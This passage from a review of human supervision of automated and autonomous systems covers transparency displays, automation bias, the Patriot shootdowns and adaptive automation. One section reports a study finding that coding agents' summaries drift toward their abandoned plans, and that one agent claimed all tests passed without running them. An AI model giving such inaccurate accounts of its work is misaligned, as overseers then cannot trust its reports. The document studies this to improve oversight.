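| 3. Expected result | Arrives 15:00, finishes 15:20, returns 15:45, or as late as 16:10 if the sand is soft. Battery on return: 45 percent. Shore covered: about 80 percent. | Is the result worth having, and is the risk acceptable? |

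With level 1 alone, the operator sees a vehicle set off to do another vehicle's job and may take this for a fault. Level 2 prevents that mistake by giving the reasons. It also lets an operator who knows that the tide will cover the coast track at 15:30 notice that the software left the tide out of its reasons. Level 3 alone would not reveal that omission, because the predicted return at 15:45 looks fine. But level 3 does show that a fifth of the shore will go unsearched, which the operator could easily miss if the reasons were sound.

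An operator who can see the reasons can also change them, for example by waiving the 16:00 deadline. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model so that information flows both ways and the machine also displays its estimate of what its human teammates are doing. If the software has wrongly inferred that the operator is watching the ground vehicle's camera, it is better for the operator to find out before the vehicle needs help.

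Most of this information would take too long to read as text. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell to give the largest icons to the vehicles that can arrive soonest, and more solid icons to those better equipped for the job. The operator can then see why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle. Fuel appears as a stack of blocks. Each plan uses some of them, and blocks turn red if a plan would take the vehicle below its refuelling line. If the radio link drops, a red cross marks where contact ended and a dashed line shows where the vehicle is programmed to go next.

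Designers do not agree on such conventions. Another project in the same Army report considered using smaller size and greater opacity to mark uncertain information. An operator trained on the first screen could misread the second, taking a small icon for a slow vehicle or a solid icon for a well-equipped one, when either meant that the sighting was doubtful.

### Drawing uncertainty

Uncertainty is the hardest part of level 3 to display, because people misread probabilities, especially extreme ones. An increase from 95 to 99 percent looks slight, but the same increase looks much larger when shown as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. Wording also matters, because people tend to take bigger risks when they see an outcome as a possible loss than when they see it as a possible success.

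Drawing on a mixed body of research, Chen and colleagues cautiously recommended showing ranges or limits instead of a bare probability, favoring graphics over numbers, describing outcomes as chances of success, and training people to read the result. In one of the studies behind this advice, on automated air traffic control, showing the limits of the uncertainty graphically worked better than giving the system's single probability estimate, but adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues also had doubts about an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about risk, because it had too many combinations to remember and some looked nearly identical.

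For the ground vehicle, "back between 15:45 and 16:10" follows this advice and is more useful than "70 percent chance of meeting the deadline", because the operator can see that the worst case is ten minutes late and decide whether that matters.

### Choosing plans for several vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment that did most for the model's reputation. In it, an operator managed several uncrewed vehicles with a planning agent, which recommended one plan for each mission and offered another as second best. The participants, all college students, completed three blocks of eight missions. They saw only basic information about the plans in one block, that information plus the agent's reasoning in another, and both of these plus its projections and uncertainty in the third. In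 every block, the agent's first choice was wrong for three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted.

Performance, trust and participants' usability ratings all rose with each increase in transparency, but workload and response time did not. Participants were best at telling good recommendations from bad ones when they had all three levels of transparency.

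Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a changed screen and a base-defence task. They compared basic information alone, basic information with reasoning, and both with the uncertainties in the plan added. People again performed better and calibrated their trust better with more transparency, and they did not report significantly more workload. But this time they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

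It is hard to tell which information produced the results. Mercado and colleagues added projections and uncertainty in one step. Stowers and colleagues meant their experiment to separate the two, but the 2018 article describes its conditions differently from the published paper, with reasoning in all three and projections added before uncertainty.

A simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad gives a somewhat cleaner comparison. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot's display, and each used four versions of it, which successively added the robot's reasons, predictions and uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, participants understood the robot's reasoning and forecast its actions better with predictions than with reasons alone, and they trusted it most in that version.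 Adding uncertainty brought no further gain, and workload was the same throughout. The differences were modest, with the display version accounting for roughly 6 to 10 percent of the variation in scores.

Under the model, reasons rather than forecasts should have improved understanding. Perhaps people grasp a reason more easily when they can see what it leads to. For example, "saving battery" means little until the display shows that the robot would otherwise run out of power before the rally point.

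### "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour"

Showing more of a machine's reasoning can also make things worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants guided a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated landscape. A software agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended changing the route, and some of its recommendations were wrong. The researchers wanted to know when people would accept its advice without enough thought, which they called complacency.

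One group was told only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead". A third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Seeing RoboLeader's reason made them less complacent and improved their choices without adding to their workload. Participants who also saw "1 hour" did about as badly as those who saw no reasons. Higher trust again went with worse decisions, as both of these groups reported trusting RoboLeader more than the best-performing group did.

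The problem was probably the ambiguity of the message more than the amount of information. "1 hour" might mean that the report is an hour old, that the fog is an hour's drive away or that it will last an hour. The experiment would have to be repeated with a clearer message, such as "fog reported at 13:30", to show that the age of information is itself unhelpful. An operator on the coast would want to know that a fog report was old.

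In the second experiment, participants could see information about both routes, and reasons made little difference overall, presumably because people could judge the routes for themselves. Personality seemed to matter more. Among those who saw reasons, people who rated themselves as less prone to complacency did better. This conflicts with the experiment that Lee and See reported, in which people who scored high on complacency caught more failures. Together, the two results are a poor basis for choosing operators by questionnaire.

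### An adviser that states its confidence

A display can also state how likely the machine's advice is to be right. A message such as "60 percent confident" gives one estimate for the whole plan, whereas a message about uncertainty in the surroundings, such as "It is unclear how fog will affect the vehicle's speed," leaves the operator to judge whether the plan will still work.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested both kinds of help together. In each of 200 missions, 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles that differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. Percentages on the screen showed how important each quality was, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. A program called the Recommender picked one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. Participants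 had 25 seconds to accept its choice or take the other vehicle.

For half the missions, the display showed only how the Recommender weighed the three qualities. For the other half, it also showed graphs of the calculation, with a symbol for each condition included, so participants could find errors. For example, a missing rain symbol meant that the Recommender had not included rain in its calculation. The researchers also put harmless errors into a tenth of the correct recommendations so that participants could not simply reject every plan that contained an error.

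| Measure | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The original article had the two acceptance rates the wrong way round, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025), in *Correction*, put right.

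Every measure improved significantly except the rejection of wrong advice. In 100 missions with 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones, these rates produce 82.5 good decisions with the basic display and 86.5 with the detailed one. Nearly all of that gain comes from participants accepting correct advice more often. They still accepted 27 percent of the wrong recommendations, even with evidence of the error in front of them. During practice missions without the Recommender, they had chosen the right vehicle about 83 percent of the time. Its advice with the basic display therefore made them faster but no more accurate, although they were still learning the task during practice.

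Other experiments have found the same tendency to agree. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice than people with a plainer one. People may take a detailed explanation as evidence that the machine is competent and accept it without reading closely enough to find the flaw.

One likely reason the students in the study by Mercado and colleagues were better at spotting bad advice is the kind of error they faced. Their agent went wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted, so participants could compare its reasons with something they knew. The Recommender made arithmetic errors, which participants could find only by checking a graph within 25 seconds. If this is right, designers should use level 2 to show assumptions that an operator can contradict, such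 as the missing tide, and leave the checking of calculations to other software.

#### What the confidence labels changed

Of the 131 participants, 67 also saw a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90 percent chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent, and the labels were accurate. People who saw the labels did no better overall than people who did not, on any measure, with either display.

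The labels did affect their decisions. When the Recommender's confidence was high, they accepted more of its correct advice (91 percent versus 87) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64 percent versus 74), and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The published rates also show where the participants' effort paid off. Every 100 missions contained 50 of each kind:

| Label | Right if people accept everything | Right in the experiment |
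|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 of 50 | about 44 of 50 |
| Somewhat confident | 30 of 50 | about 41 of 50 |

People's own judgement added eleven good decisions when the Recommender's confidence was lower and none when it was high. But their correct decisions took 10.3 seconds with the high-confidence label and 12 seconds without it, so they spent almost as long on the cases where checking gained them nothing. An accurate label could be more useful for deciding where to spend time. This matters most to someone with other work to do, and Tatasciore and colleagues note that the experiments in which graded warnings helped had given people a second task. The checking rule still applies, though, and a one-in-ten chance of sending a weapon to the wrong place justifies a great deal of checking.

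Confidence labels worked well in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues discuss, in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the adviser's changing confidence followed wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. The adviser was right 89 percent of the time at high confidence but only 25 percent at low confidence, so rejecting its low-confidence advice was usually correct. In the 2024 experiment, even low-confidence advice was more likely right than wrong, so someone unable to check it should have accepted it.

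A label is therefore most useful when it changes what the operator should do. On the coast, "somewhat confident that the cove is empty" helps if it leads the operator to send a second vehicle. But a common strategy among the pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice, which meant losing the quarter of it that was right.

### Navigators and pilots

Students have no experience of the job and little at stake. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, and examined how transparency affected their situation awareness, workload and performance. Their task is closer to supervising the uncrewed boat than to choosing between two plans, because a navigator has to understand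 what the system is going to do while the traffic around the ship keeps moving.

Tatasciore and colleagues count this study among those of experts that have generally supported transparency, but they also cite it as a reason for care when decisions are urgent. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close about 150 metres in ten seconds, so even a good explanation leaves less room to manoeuvre if it takes ten seconds to read.

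An Army experiment had less favourable results. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once on a computer: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. Software estimated their workload and took over a task, or suggested doing so, when the estimate crossed a threshold. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimate and the thresholds and let the aviator adjust some of the software's decisions.

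Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload, reduced comprehension and did not raise trust. They advised designers to show such information only on demand. The comprehension scores support this advice. With the panel, they fell from 0.70 to 0.57 when the software took over tasks by itself, and from 0.85 to 0.82 when the aviator decided.

The other averages in their report don't fit the conclusion well. The aviators rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with or without the panel, and their pupils, which widen with mental effort, widened less with the panel. According to the report's summary, aviators anticipated what would happen next better with the plain display, but the average scores were 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it. The panel also dealt mainly with the aviator's own estimated workload, so the experiment provides little evidence about showing a vehicle's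 reasons. Information on demand is sensible for a crowded screen, but this experiment does not strongly support it.

### Why the reviews disagree

A meta-analysis of 81 studies by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found benefits from transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it, along with two reviews that did not pool results statistically, to support the view that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

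In the same year, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi completed a more sceptical doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. It found that ten comparable studies do not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average.

The two analyses used different sets of comparisons. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) included only experiments that assigned conditions at random, involved uncertainty and vulnerability, and defined transparency as the disclosure of information about the automation. Each experiment also had to fit one of three comparisons, which separated experiments that disclosed one additional type of information from those that disclosed two or more. Of the 46 experiments that qualified, 30 measured task performance. The analysis of ten studies used only comparisons between providing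 one type of information and not providing it.

This rule makes the studies more alike, but it also selects the smallest changes. Going from level 1 to all three levels, as some of the experiments on vehicle plans did, adds several types of information at once. An analysis that includes such contrasts will tend to find larger effects, but it cannot show which type of information produced them. According to Rajabiyazdi's rival analysis, the larger meta-analysis did not specify its basis of comparison. If that is accurate, readers cannot tell what "more transparency" meant across the 81 studies.

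The tasks and measures differed too. Rajabiyazdi's ten studies ranged from single tasks to several at once, and participants' skills ranged from basic to high. A display that helps someone comparing two plans at leisure may hinder someone who is also tracking a target. The ten-study analysis covered only task performance, while Sargent and colleagues also considered workload, trust and situation awareness, which a display can improve without improving decisions.

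The number of studies alone could produce the disagreement. Suppose that transparency has an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, a smallish effect, but that the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose also that each study measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.25. The standard error of the average over k studies is then √((0.4² + 0.25²) / k). To predict the effect in a new system, the variation between systems has to be added back, which gives √(0.4² + (0.4² + 0.25²) / k). The 95 percent ranges come out as follows:

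| Studies | Average effect | Effect in a new system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.04 to 0.64 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| 81 | 0.20 to 0.40 | −0.5 to 1.1 |

With these invented but plausible figures, a reviewer with 81 studies can rule out an average effect of zero and a reviewer with ten cannot, even though the true effect is the same. Rajabiyazdi did not find a dependable benefit, but that does not show there is none. She also had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that journals had published mainly the successful ones. Such selective publication is a risk for any meta-analysis of this literature and would make transparency look better than it is.

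The right-hand column matters more to someone building a control station. Although the average benefit across 81 studies is clear, a new display could easily make its operators perform worse. Rajabiyazdi is therefore right to doubt that transparency is a general principle, whichever average is correct. A programme office that adds a panel showing the machine's reasons has to test it on its own operators and tasks.

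These studies are also hard to interpret because a transparent display usually gives people more information about the task as well as about the machine. If the display lists the tide, the operator may choose better simply because of that information. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of the additional information from that of the recommendation.

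### When the machine writes its own report

In all these experiments, people designed the display, and its contents came from the system's data; the Recommender's graphs, for example, showed the numbers it had used. An AI agent built on a language model can instead write its own account in ordinary sentences, which is attractive for a busy operator and fits with spoken orders. But findings about designed displays may not carry over to such accounts.

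Software developers already depend on summaries that coding agents write of their own work. They give an agent a task, leave it to work and read its summary when they return. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares these summaries with automatic logs of the agents' actions, such as reading a file, changing it or running a test. The study collected 5,851 sessions by real developers, containing 355,942 actions. In the 5,115 sessions that had both a usable report and a log, the average report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. A language model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log scored about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

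The 9 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a summary should be much shorter than the log. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so a typical report could cover only about 7 percent of the actions in a typical session. Reports were also only slightly less complete, by 1.6 percentage points, in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's work. An incomplete report is therefore useless as a warning, since reports leave out nearly as much when the work needs no changes.

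The content of the reports is more worrying. Agents abandoned an average of 28 percent of their planned steps. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to match what it had done, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. This trend was clear (rank correlation 0.55), although the measure was coarse because the reports were so short. Some agents also reported results that the log did not support. One reported that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files without running them.

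The frequency of such unsupported claims remains uncertain. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge the claims that simple rules could not match. They checked 99 of its judgments by hand and found it far too lenient, so they drew no conclusion from its overall figure. They studied only coding agents and did not establish why the reports drift.

The same weakness would matter on the coast if spray blocked the boat's camera for ten minutes of its search. A map drawn from the boat's position and camera data would colour in only the water the camera had covered, leaving a blank strip that the operator would notice even without suspecting a problem. A written report might read "Searched the north cove, no craft found", which omits the ten-minute interruption and matches what the operator expected to hear.

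Sensors also fail, and a designer may have chosen the wrong things to display. But a position receiver has no access to the plan, so its errors are not biased towards the plan. It also fills the same field every time, so missing data shows up as a blank. A language model selects what to include in each new report, and the same process produces both the text and the behaviour it describes. This matters most for level 2, the machine's reasons. In the 2024 experiment, a missing rain symbol proved that the Recommender had not taken rain into account. If a language model writes the reasons after a route has been chosen, they may include the tide even though it played no part in the choice. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers.

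They recommend showing the report beside the plan and the log, and marking any claimed result that has no check in the log. A vehicle's control station could go further and let a language model put into words only what the log establishes. The software would then not report "cove clear" while the camera's record had a gap.

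## Monitoring, surprise and taking back control

Even a good display helps only if the operator looks at it in time. Someone who has watched a reliable machine for hours is often slow to notice that it has gone wrong, and even slower to take over. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem because the person is no longer part of the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that controls the machine.

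### Fifty seconds from the rocks

Suppose the uncrewed boat is searching the north cove at 4 metres per second, 200 metres off the rocks, when its position receiver develops a fault and the boat turns towards the shore. It will reach the rocks in 50 seconds. With invented but plausible times, those seconds might pass like this:

| Event | Time since the fault | Distance from the rocks |
|---|---|---|
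| Boat turns towards the shore | 0 seconds | 200 metres |
| Depth alarm sounds | 15 seconds | 140 metres |
| Operator finds the boat's screen | 22 seconds | 112 metres |
| Operator works out what is wrong | 40 seconds | 40 metres |
| Operator has the helm and the boat responds | 50 seconds | 0 metres |

After two quiet hours, the operator's attention has already drifted by the time the fault occurs. Staying alert while nothing happens is hard mental work, and Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, considers it unrealistic to expect people to do it for long. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on air defence for more than 35 years, quotes a general's description of the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Attention may not always drift this badly. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and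 Engagement*, describe mixed findings from partly automated cars, where only some studies recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road.

The operator's knowledge of the boat is also out of date. People learn where a boat is and how it is handling by steering it, but a supervisor has to check deliberately. If the operator last looked closely eight minutes ago, the boat has since travelled almost two kilometres.

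The alarm sounds late. The autopilot still places the boat on its search line because it relies on the faulty receiver, so the software reports no error. Only the depth sounder gives a warning, and the operator has to work out whether the water is shallow or the sounder is faulty. The chart shows the boat in deep water, which makes the sounder seem wrong.

By the time the operator has worked out which instrument to believe, the boat is 40 metres from the rocks in fog, with no reliable position. The operator then has to start steering in conditions that would challenge someone who had been at the helm all day. Long reliance on automation may also have weakened the operator's skills, a problem Hawley notes among airline pilots.

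A faster diagnosis would help, and so would an action the operator can take before diagnosing the problem. If the operator presses "stop" on first seeing the boat's screen, and the boat takes ten seconds to stop, it comes to rest at least 70 metres from the rocks. The operator can then look for the cause, provided the current is not carrying the boat ashore.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it normally works. For example, an operator might not look at the boat's video for an hour because the detection software is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. An operator with this bias might see a dark shape at the waterline in the video and dismiss it because the software has reported nothing.

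Researchers don't use "complacency" and "automation bias" consistently. Wright and colleagues applied "complacency" to people who accepted RoboLeader's route changes without enough thought, which is closer to automation bias. Others treat poor monitoring as a result of automation bias. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A prompt to look at the video may help a complacent operator, but it does nothing for someone who has already looked and deferred to the software. That person needs evidence from another source, such as a second vehicle's camera, and permission to act on it.

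Expertise only partly protects people from automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors. A little knowledge of AI may even increase it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in an international security setting, with help from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject an algorithm's help, while those who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

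Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding. If the same is true of soldiers, a short briefing on AI could make recruits who are too wary of a machine follow it too readily. The experiment can't establish that, because it taught no one about AI and only compared people who already differed in what they knew, and probably in much else. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and a description of the adviser as highly competent also affected their decisions. A commander can control at least how the adviser is described.

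### What more automation costs when it fails

How hard it is to take over also depends on how much of the job the machine was doing. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree.

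| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery from failure. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

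Recovery seemed to suffer most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them measured recovery, so the average tau of −0.90 for recovery is very uncertain. A plausible explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation first, and they still have that understanding when the machine fails.

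*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with simulated pilots that supports this. In one condition, a computer found and identified targets while the pilots kept control of weapon release. The pilots responded faster to monitoring tasks in this condition than under full automation. On the coast, this would favour software that marks suspicious shapes and leaves the operator to decide which vehicle to send.

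Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students, so the trade-off may not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. At higher degrees of automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that laboratory tasks are a poor guide to complex systems because these differ in kind from simple ones.

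Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, so it would be no surprise if more help from it did no harm. The experiment also did not measure routine performance. It assessed situation awareness by asking crews which readings mattered, whereas a crew in trouble needs to know what the readings are. The crews' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the trade-off.

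The experiment was also small, with eight crews in each condition. If eight crews each work under two conditions, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The reply is persuasive about the experiment's limits, but it does not show that the trade-off holds for experts, which Wickens and colleagues call an open question. Until someone settles it, designers would be wise to assume that operators will recover badly when the automation itself fails, and to test them on such failures.

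### Two aircraft and the Patriot

Patriot, an Army air defence system, is one of the few automated weapons with a long public record of what happened when its operators had to step in. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

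On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says that a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and judged that the shot was within the rules.

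Eleven days later, a battery reported that an American F/A-18 near Karbala was an Iraqi missile. The command centre and a second battery made the same mistake. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the investigators concluded that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The interceptors killed the pilot, Nathan White. The stations' agreement was weak evidence, because batteries with the same equipment can make the same mistake.

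Hawley, who led the Army's study of how crews had come to make such errors, gives a different account, in which there was no missile and electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track. He says the interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile at the end of its flight and picked up the F/A-18 instead. The official summary did not explain how operators could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile, so the public record does not settle which account is correct.

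#### Software and identification

In the Tornado's case, the software defined anti-radiation missiles too broadly. Its criteria covered the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat. It also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited to fire.

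Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that a series of operational tests had already alerted the Army to misclassifications. Developers did not fully correct them, and knowledge of the problem did not reach the training courses. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is much more likely.

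Electronic identification failed as well. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit did not warn of every such failure. The two airmen also had a monitoring problem, because without a warning they had no reason to use the procedure for a broken transponder. The Patriot battery could not try a second, simpler code because nobody had loaded it.

#### What the crews could see

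The displays' role is harder to judge. The Defense Science Board (2005) listed them among features that were "a poor match" for conditions in Iraq, but the full report is classified. The communications equipment for the battery that shot down the Tornado was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw a threatening symbol without the wider picture of the airspace. The board of inquiry thought that picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. A better screen alone could not have supplied the missing information.

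#### Training

Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado had practised against generic threats and had little preparation for false alarms. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the skills for keeping track of aircraft had atrophied because it had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Hawley adds that the Army put inexperienced people in key positions and rewarded them for performing drills correctly. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

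#### Command

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. When the false track appeared, an officer at the command centre gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

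Because of the safeguard, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unjust, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. A weaker source, NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, adds that investigators found a breach of the procedures for readying the launchers. Command also contributed to the earlier case, since the planners who set the Tornado's route home had not accounted for where the batteries were.

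#### Why rare errors were enough

Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If its software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew correctly told that the system was right about 99.99 percent of flights would still have had good reason to doubt any given alarm. Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries did hit friendly aircraft.

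The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control but recognised why the automation existed. Heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, and Patriot probably stopped all nine missiles it engaged in Iraq. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask permission, so the restriction largely took Patriot out of the fight. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), later changes included satellite radios and better classification software. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

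Human approval doesn't add much protection either if the person has the same false picture of the situation as the machine. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another F/A-18 in December 2024, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The ship's captain decided to engage, which investigators quoted by Task & Purpose called "neither reasonable nor prudent".

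### Shifting the work during a mission

Too much automation leaves people unprepared and too little can overwhelm them, so designers have tried varying the amount during a mission. In adaptive automation, the system moves tasks between person and machine, while in adaptable automation the operator decides when to move them.

An adaptive system needs a trigger, which can be an event, a sign of strain in the operator or a drop in performance. On the coast, the software might take over the ground vehicle's camera search when two other vehicles raise alerts at once, when the operator's heart rate changes, or when the operator leaves two messages unanswered. It hands the search back when things calm down.

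A badly chosen threshold can make the system switch back and forth. Suppose the software starts helping when the operator's estimated workload rises above 70 out of 100 and stops when it falls below 70. Its help lowers the workload, so it soon stops, and the workload rises again. Continuing to help until the estimate falls to 50 prevents most of this switching, and a few seconds' warning before each change gives the operator time to prepare.

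Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive and adaptable automation. The effects below are given as Hedges' g, which is close to Cohen's d.

| Outcome | Average benefit (g) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

A benefit of 0.35 means that a person using such a system would outperform a person without it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the system made no difference. The figures are approximate, and the comparison group mixes manual control with fixed automation. The average could therefore show a benefit even if adaptive systems were much better than manual control but no better than well-designed fixed automation. The safety result relies largely on laboratory measures such as situation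 awareness scores, rather than on accidents.

In Johnson's analysis, triggers based on the operator's state gave the strongest gains, and triggers based on performance gave the weakest. When software takes over after a mistake, people can feel rebuked, and they may already be correcting the mistake themselves. Letting the operator decide avoids this and may keep the operator better informed. The Army aviators tested by Vogl and colleagues scored higher on comprehension when they controlled the changes than when the software did. However, this gives an overloaded operator one more decision to make.

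Johnson found very little evidence on whether people keep their manual skills. Only two of the studies tested people on the manual task afterwards, and their results were mixed. Returning work to the operator from time to time should help, but each return is a takeover and needs the same care. The software could hand back a camera search during a quiet spell. Handing back the helm near rocks would force an out-of-practice operator to take over at a dangerous moment, which the returns are meant to prevent.

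### When a surprise may be right

In a 2026 War on the Rocks essay, a test pilot of collaborative combat aircraft argues that treating unexpected behaviour as a sign of trouble, as the discussion so far has done, will waste the aircraft's main advantage. Conventional flight software follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, so an unexpected action usually means a fault. The newer software agents can find solutions that nobody programmed, so operators who stop every surprise will discard good decisions along with bad ones.

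In the essay's example, a patrol area loses one corner. A person would shift the route slightly and keep following the boundary. An agent might cut across to cover more ground, which looks wrong but may be better. The pilot wants a manual for supervising agents on any aircraft that teaches operators to judge such behaviour on its merits. It would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent instead of for a human pilot, express risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

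The argument is right that surprise and error are different. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous mistake in every 100 manoeuvres, which always surprises the operator, and that four of the 99 sound manoeuvres are also surprising. An operator who stops every surprising manoeuvre will then stop four sound manoeuvres for every dangerous one.

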